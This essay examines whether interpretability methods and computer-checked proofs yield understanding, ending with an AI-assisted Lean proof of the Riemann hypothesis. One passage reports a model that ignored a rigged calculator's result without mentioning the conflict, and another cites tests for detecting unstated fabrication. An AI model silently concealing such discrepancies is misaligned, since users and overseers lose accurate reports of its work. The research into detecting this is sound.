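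The researchers also used the descriptions to try to change the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and had to write the second. The description suggested that it was planning to end its line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots". They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme as they intended about half the time, which is good evidence that the description had captured something the model was using.

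Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, train a model to take a single activation from another model and reconstruct the text that the other model has read. A separate model then answers questions using only the reconstructed text, so a reader can see whether a wrong answer came from a bad reconstruction. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, their best versions scored about 0.62 out of 1 both for the gist of the text and for its details. The strongest earlier method they tested, from *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), scored 0.45 for gist and 0.53 for details. They didn't include natural language autoencoders in the comparison. Even with an accurate reconstruction, a reader would still need to find out how the model interpreted the text.

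The newest tests, from November, are closer to that question. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) check whether descriptions reveal that a hint misled a model or that the model made something up without saying so. They improved the results by letting the descriptions draw on several layers and positions, and they also reduced the number of false claims. All the scores rose early in training, but longer training sometimes made the descriptions worse at these tasks.

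### Whether a mechanism shows why an answer seemed right

In another of Fraser-Taliente's cases, we can find out a lot about the model and still be unsure of its reasons. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a calculator tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before the tool replied. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

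We now know a good deal about what caused the answer, but the graph doesn't show whether the model concluded that the tool was broken, which would be an excellent reason to ignore it, or whether its earlier answer simply had more influence. The descriptions mention incorrectness and deception when the model gives its answer, and the researchers take this to mean that it registered the discrepancy, not that it planned to deceive. Even if they are right, the model could have registered the discrepancy without concluding that the tool was broken.

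In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez criticises Adrian Erasmus and colleagues for claiming that we can explain how a network classified an image by listing all its weights and connections, from which the result follows. Páez objects that such a list doesn't make the relation between input and output intelligible, because the effect of changing one input depends on all the others. He also says nobody can verify the weights inside a network. This second objection is less convincing, since anyone who has a copy of the model can read them.

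Páez judges understanding of a model largely by whether someone can answer "what if" questions about it. Knowing what influenced a network's answer may not be enough for this. In one study he cites, maps of the parts of an image that had mattered to a network gave people very little help in predicting its answers to new images. He recommends simplified models, such as short decision trees, which are false in detail but "true enough" to reason with.

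He is surely right about the list of weights, which no person could use. An attribution graph does better by his standard, because people can use it to predict what happens when they suppress the 6. But his standard would also be met by someone who could answer every "what if" question by calculation alone, and there is an argument that this person might still be missing something:

1. A complete account of a model's mechanism would let us predict all its answers, including what it would answer if we changed any part of it.
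2. We could make these predictions without knowing what any of the parts represent.
3. To see why a conclusion looked right, we have to see some consideration as supporting it.
4. If we don't know what the parts represent, we have no consideration to see in this way.
5. So we could predict everything the model does and still not see why its conclusions looked right.

We can try this on the question about Dallas by replacing the labels in the graph with numbers. Feature 1 activates feature 2, and features 2 and 3 together activate feature 4. If we know the strength of each connection, we can predict what suppressing feature 2 will do, but we can't see why anyone would go from 2 and 3 to 4. Chalmers similarly says that an account of a system's algorithm may predict its actions without explaining why it performed them. Mia's statistical explanation of Ava's decision was also accurate but left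 out why leaving appealed to Ava.

The obvious reply is to put the labels back. Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, so the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. Anyone can follow that, and the experiment with California shows that the step through Texas affected the answer, so the mechanism seems to be a piece of reasoning. The same is true of the sum. A person who thought "it's a bit over 90 and it ends in 5" would have a good reason to say 95, and would arguably be thinking more like the model than someone who carried the 1.

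I think this reply succeeds against anyone who says that looking inside a model can only reveal causes. It doesn't refute the argument, which is about predictions made without the labels. We need an account of what the model's parts represent, together with evidence that those parts produced the answer. The combination is valuable because, as Davidson pointed out, someone can have a reason and act on a different one. A chain of thought leaves us with the same worry about a model, and an experiment on the model's features can rule out some alternative explanations of its answer.

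The labels on a model's features are the weak point, because researchers choose them by looking at examples. Chalmers notes that a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" can also respond to other bridges. Even correct labels don't show that the model infers one thing from another, since a Texas feature might activate an Austin feature only by association. Sometimes there is no further reasoning to find. When a model adds numbers ending in 6 and 9, it goes straight to 5 as the last digit, as most adults do, and they would be puzzled if asked why 5 looked right.

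The labels matter most when the model is wrong. Suppose it said the capital of the state containing Dallas was Houston. If the graph went from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "largest city" to "Houston", we could understand the mistake, because many people assume that a state's largest city is its capital. If it went from "Texas" to "Houston" through a feature that nobody could label, we might still find the faulty connection, use it to predict which other capitals the model would get wrong, and even repair it, but we would still not understand why the model thought of Houston.

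## Proofs that are checked but not grasped

Many of the doubts about a model's explanations don't apply to mathematical proofs. A proof supports its theorem whether or not it records how the prover thought of it, so it doesn't need to be faithful in the way a chain of thought should be. But people can know that every step of a proof is correct and still not see why the theorem is true.

### Adding up odd numbers

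The first few odd numbers add up to squares: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. In general, the first n odd numbers add up to n². We can prove this with a little algebra:

1. For n = 1, the sum is 1, which is 1².
2. Suppose the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, so adding it gives n² + 2n + 1.
3. That equals (n + 1)², so if the rule holds for n, it also holds for n + 1.
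4. Starting from 1, we can repeat this step until we reach any number we like.

Someone could check all four lines, accept the theorem and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. A picture may help:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

The grid contains one 1, three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s, and each new digit forms a border along two sides of the previous square. To enlarge a square of side n, we add n digits along one side, n along the other and one in the corner. That makes 2n + 1, which is always the next odd number.

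A reader who sees this can also answer some "what if" questions. If we leave out the 1, the sum 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 is a five-by-five square with one corner missing, which is 24. If we add 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 instead, each number is one more than the odd number before it, so the sum is the four-by-four square plus 4, which is 20. A reader who has only checked the algebra could work these out too, but might have to start again each time.

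Whether a picture or a formula explains something depends partly on the reader. A practised reader may see the border in "n² + 2n + 1" straight away, while someone else may look at the grid and see only digits. The grid also shows just one case, so the reader has to notice that nothing about the border depends on the number 4.

Neither version records how anyone first thought of the theorem. Perhaps someone worked out 4, 9 and 16 and recognised the squares, or perhaps someone was arranging pebbles. Recognising the squares would have been a good reason to look for a proof, but patterns like this can mislead. If we mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the largest possible number of regions is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but 31 for six. A reader can know everything that supports the theorem without knowing how it was discovered, just as Collingwood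 could rethink Euclid's proof without knowing how Euclid came to think of it.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write proofs for a computer to check. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that most of Lean translates what the author wrote into a very basic logical language. A small part called the kernel then checks the translation step by step. For the proof about odd numbers, the kernel would check the case n = 1 and the step from n to n + 1, and confirm that the rules allow the general conclusion. It would also accept a proof full of pointless detours.

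Lean certifies only the statement at the top of the file, so a person has to check that it is the one we care about. Suppose someone writes the odd numbers as 2k + 1 but starts counting at k = 1 instead of k = 0. Lean could then certify that the first n of them add up to n² + 2n. That is true of 3 + 5 + 7 and so on, but our theorem is about 1 + 3 + 5 and so on.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has proposed asking four questions about any proof checked in Lean: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. A proof can pass all four tests without anyone understanding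 it.

### Proofs too long to survey

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations, which took a computer more than 1,000 hours to check. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that a traditional proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read through and check it. Nobody could check Appel and Haken's proof this way. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem is relying partly on something like an experiment, and has changed the meaning of "proof".

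Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how we find out whether something is a proof, not what makes it one. That seems right, and proof checkers have since given us another way to find out. By 2005 Georges Gonthier had written out the whole four-colour proof for the checker Coq, which accepted it. This answers most of Tymoczko's worry about relying on the original programs, though we still have to trust a computer.

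In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand the proof, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth. He had learned something similar from his early work on foliations, a topic in geometry. After he proved a string of impressive theorems, other mathematicians began to leave the field, partly because his papers gave them results without the way of thinking behind them.

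Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* suggests that for most of history, convincing people of a theorem and explaining it were the same act, because nobody could check a proof without following its reasoning. This is slightly overstated, since a reader can follow every line of the proof about the odd numbers and still be puzzled. But that reader has at least been through the argument, whereas a computer-checked proof may be one that nobody has been through.

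### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, have a real part of ½. If true, it limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that this estimate can't be wrong by more than about 550.

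On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note in place of a paper. The next day the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified it as correct. Their joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expresses "full confidence" in the proof. They had used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. Buzzard's first question was easy to answer, because Mathlib already contained a one-line definition of the hypothesis, written by someone other than Alpöge.

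So within a day, anyone who trusted the checkers knew that the hypothesis follows from the basic axioms of mathematics, but nobody could explain why. Alpöge was better placed than most to explain it, since he had chosen the approach. But he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand, according to a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

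Conrad has a point, because readers can normally ask an author what a step is for. But publishing the code let others start looking for the ideas at once. Alpöge later said that he hadn't wanted to attach a "slop writeup" to the problem, and that a widely repeated figure of 250,000 pages for a readable version had been a joke. He also said the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles" (Business Standard, *Riemann puzzle*). The garbage doesn't affect the kernel's check, but it makes the code much harder to follow, because a reader has to work out which lines matter.

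### Getting the ideas out

The number theorist Abhishek Saha told WIRED that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it. He said that if mathematicians understand this proof, they may be able to build on it, make new conjectures or even start new fields (WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明*). He expected them to shorten it to under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

The code shrank much faster than that. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, posted a proof of the same five main theorems in 76,000 lines. They also made a more readable version. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* gives its length as about 300,000 lines, about four times as long as the short one. Shortening a proof removes the garbage, but it can also remove things that help a reader follow it.

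Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then set out the main argument in 15 steps. It connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, which belong to other parts of number theory. One of its central ideas is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. A much simpler case shows how such a conflict might be useful. A whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size. So if we can show that a number is divisible by 2²⁰ and smaller than a million in size, it must be zero, even if we can't calculate it.

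That gives an outsider some sense of the strategy, but a mathematician needs the details too. One project produced an exposition of 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki produced another of 1,155. AI did much of the work on both, and nobody had independently reviewed either in full when Root.cz reported on them. A team in Zagreb under Siniša Slijepčević also turned the code into an article, which they believe was the first such article. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, Slijepčević says this took heavy use of AI, tools the team had built and some understanding of the relevant mathematics. He thinks giving the proof a clearer logical structure mattered more than translating it.

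The shortest account came from Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, on 2 December. Her note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, is six pages long, and she wrote it with help from ChatGPT. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Take a certain weighted sum over primes, and look at its value only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on.
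2. Multiply the value at j⁴ by 4j³. This is roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so values count for more where they are further apart.
3. Suppose that the average of the results never grows faster than a certain rate.
4. A single zero of the zeta function in the wrong place would make the sum swing upwards too strongly for that.
5. So there is no such zero, and the Riemann hypothesis is true.

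Holtz proves that the limit on growth implies the hypothesis, using only results that mathematicians knew before 20 November. She doesn't prove the hardest part, that the limit holds, and relies on the Lean proof for it. A reader who has worked through her note can therefore see why the third line leads to the fifth, but has to take the third line on trust.

James Maynard of Oxford described the remaining task as isolating the essential ideas in such a huge formalisation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*. People had made real progress on this within two weeks. It would be wrong to call the proof beyond human understanding, but reading Holtz's six pages doesn't guarantee that someone understands it.

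### How the prover got there

Even a perfect exposition of the proof might not explain how Alpöge and Claude found it. In his note, parts of which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he steered the work towards a situation like a toy problem in which two quite different ideas already came together. The argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement about a simpler number system.

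Stepanov wanted to show that certain equations have few solutions. He constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, as (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero 20 times over, there are at most five solutions. The repeated zeros conflict with the low degree much as divisibility conflicts with size in Rubinstein's account.

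We can detect a repeated zero by differentiating, since (x − 3)² and its derivative, 2(x − 3), are both zero at 3. But we can't differentiate a whole number, so Alpöge needed a substitute. He and Claude found one in a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which imitates a repeated zero. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, which is 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge thought this would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but he also wondered what else it could be.

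Both reactions make sense. In Stepanov's argument, more repeats give a tighter limit, so once we know what the lifts are for, we can see why a long chain would help. But this reason for the step may not be what led Claude to it.

The mathematician Terence Tao calls the knowledge that surrounds a proof its "penumbra". Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* explains that people who spend months on a theorem gradually learn why some approaches fail, which steps are essential and which are technical details, and that this influences how they write the proof up. Readers of the Lean code had little of this knowledge to help them.

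Mathematicians can sometimes grasp an AI's proof on their own. In October OpenAI published a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could put the argument in half a page. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said the proof used many things people had "toyed with", though they may have lacked the courage or foresight to combine them (Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*). If so, mathematicians could recognise the reasons for the theorem fairly easily once they saw them together, but nothing had led them to combine those reasons themselves.

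Another case shows that a person can ignore how a prover reached a theorem and still understand it better than the existing proof allows. In the summer of 2026, Claude tried more than 600 approaches to proving the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but then made a large advance on a related problem about the zeta function, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine later confirmed the result by a different, more intuitive method and went further. In Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*, he compares Claude to big machines that extract a treasure from an archaeological site, whereas people dig carefully to learn how it got there.

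The comparison is good, but it could suggest that Lamzouri retraced Claude's steps, when in fact he found other reasons for the same conclusion. A complete record of Claude's failed attempts might show why it turned to the related problem, but would probably do little to explain why the result is true. Lamzouri's proof may explain that very well, though it contains nothing about Claude.

The same will be true of √X, however clearly someone eventually explains the proof. Claude may have tried several lengths until one worked, calculated backwards from the limit it needed, or guessed from the ½ in the hypothesis. The finished Lean code could be identical in all three cases.
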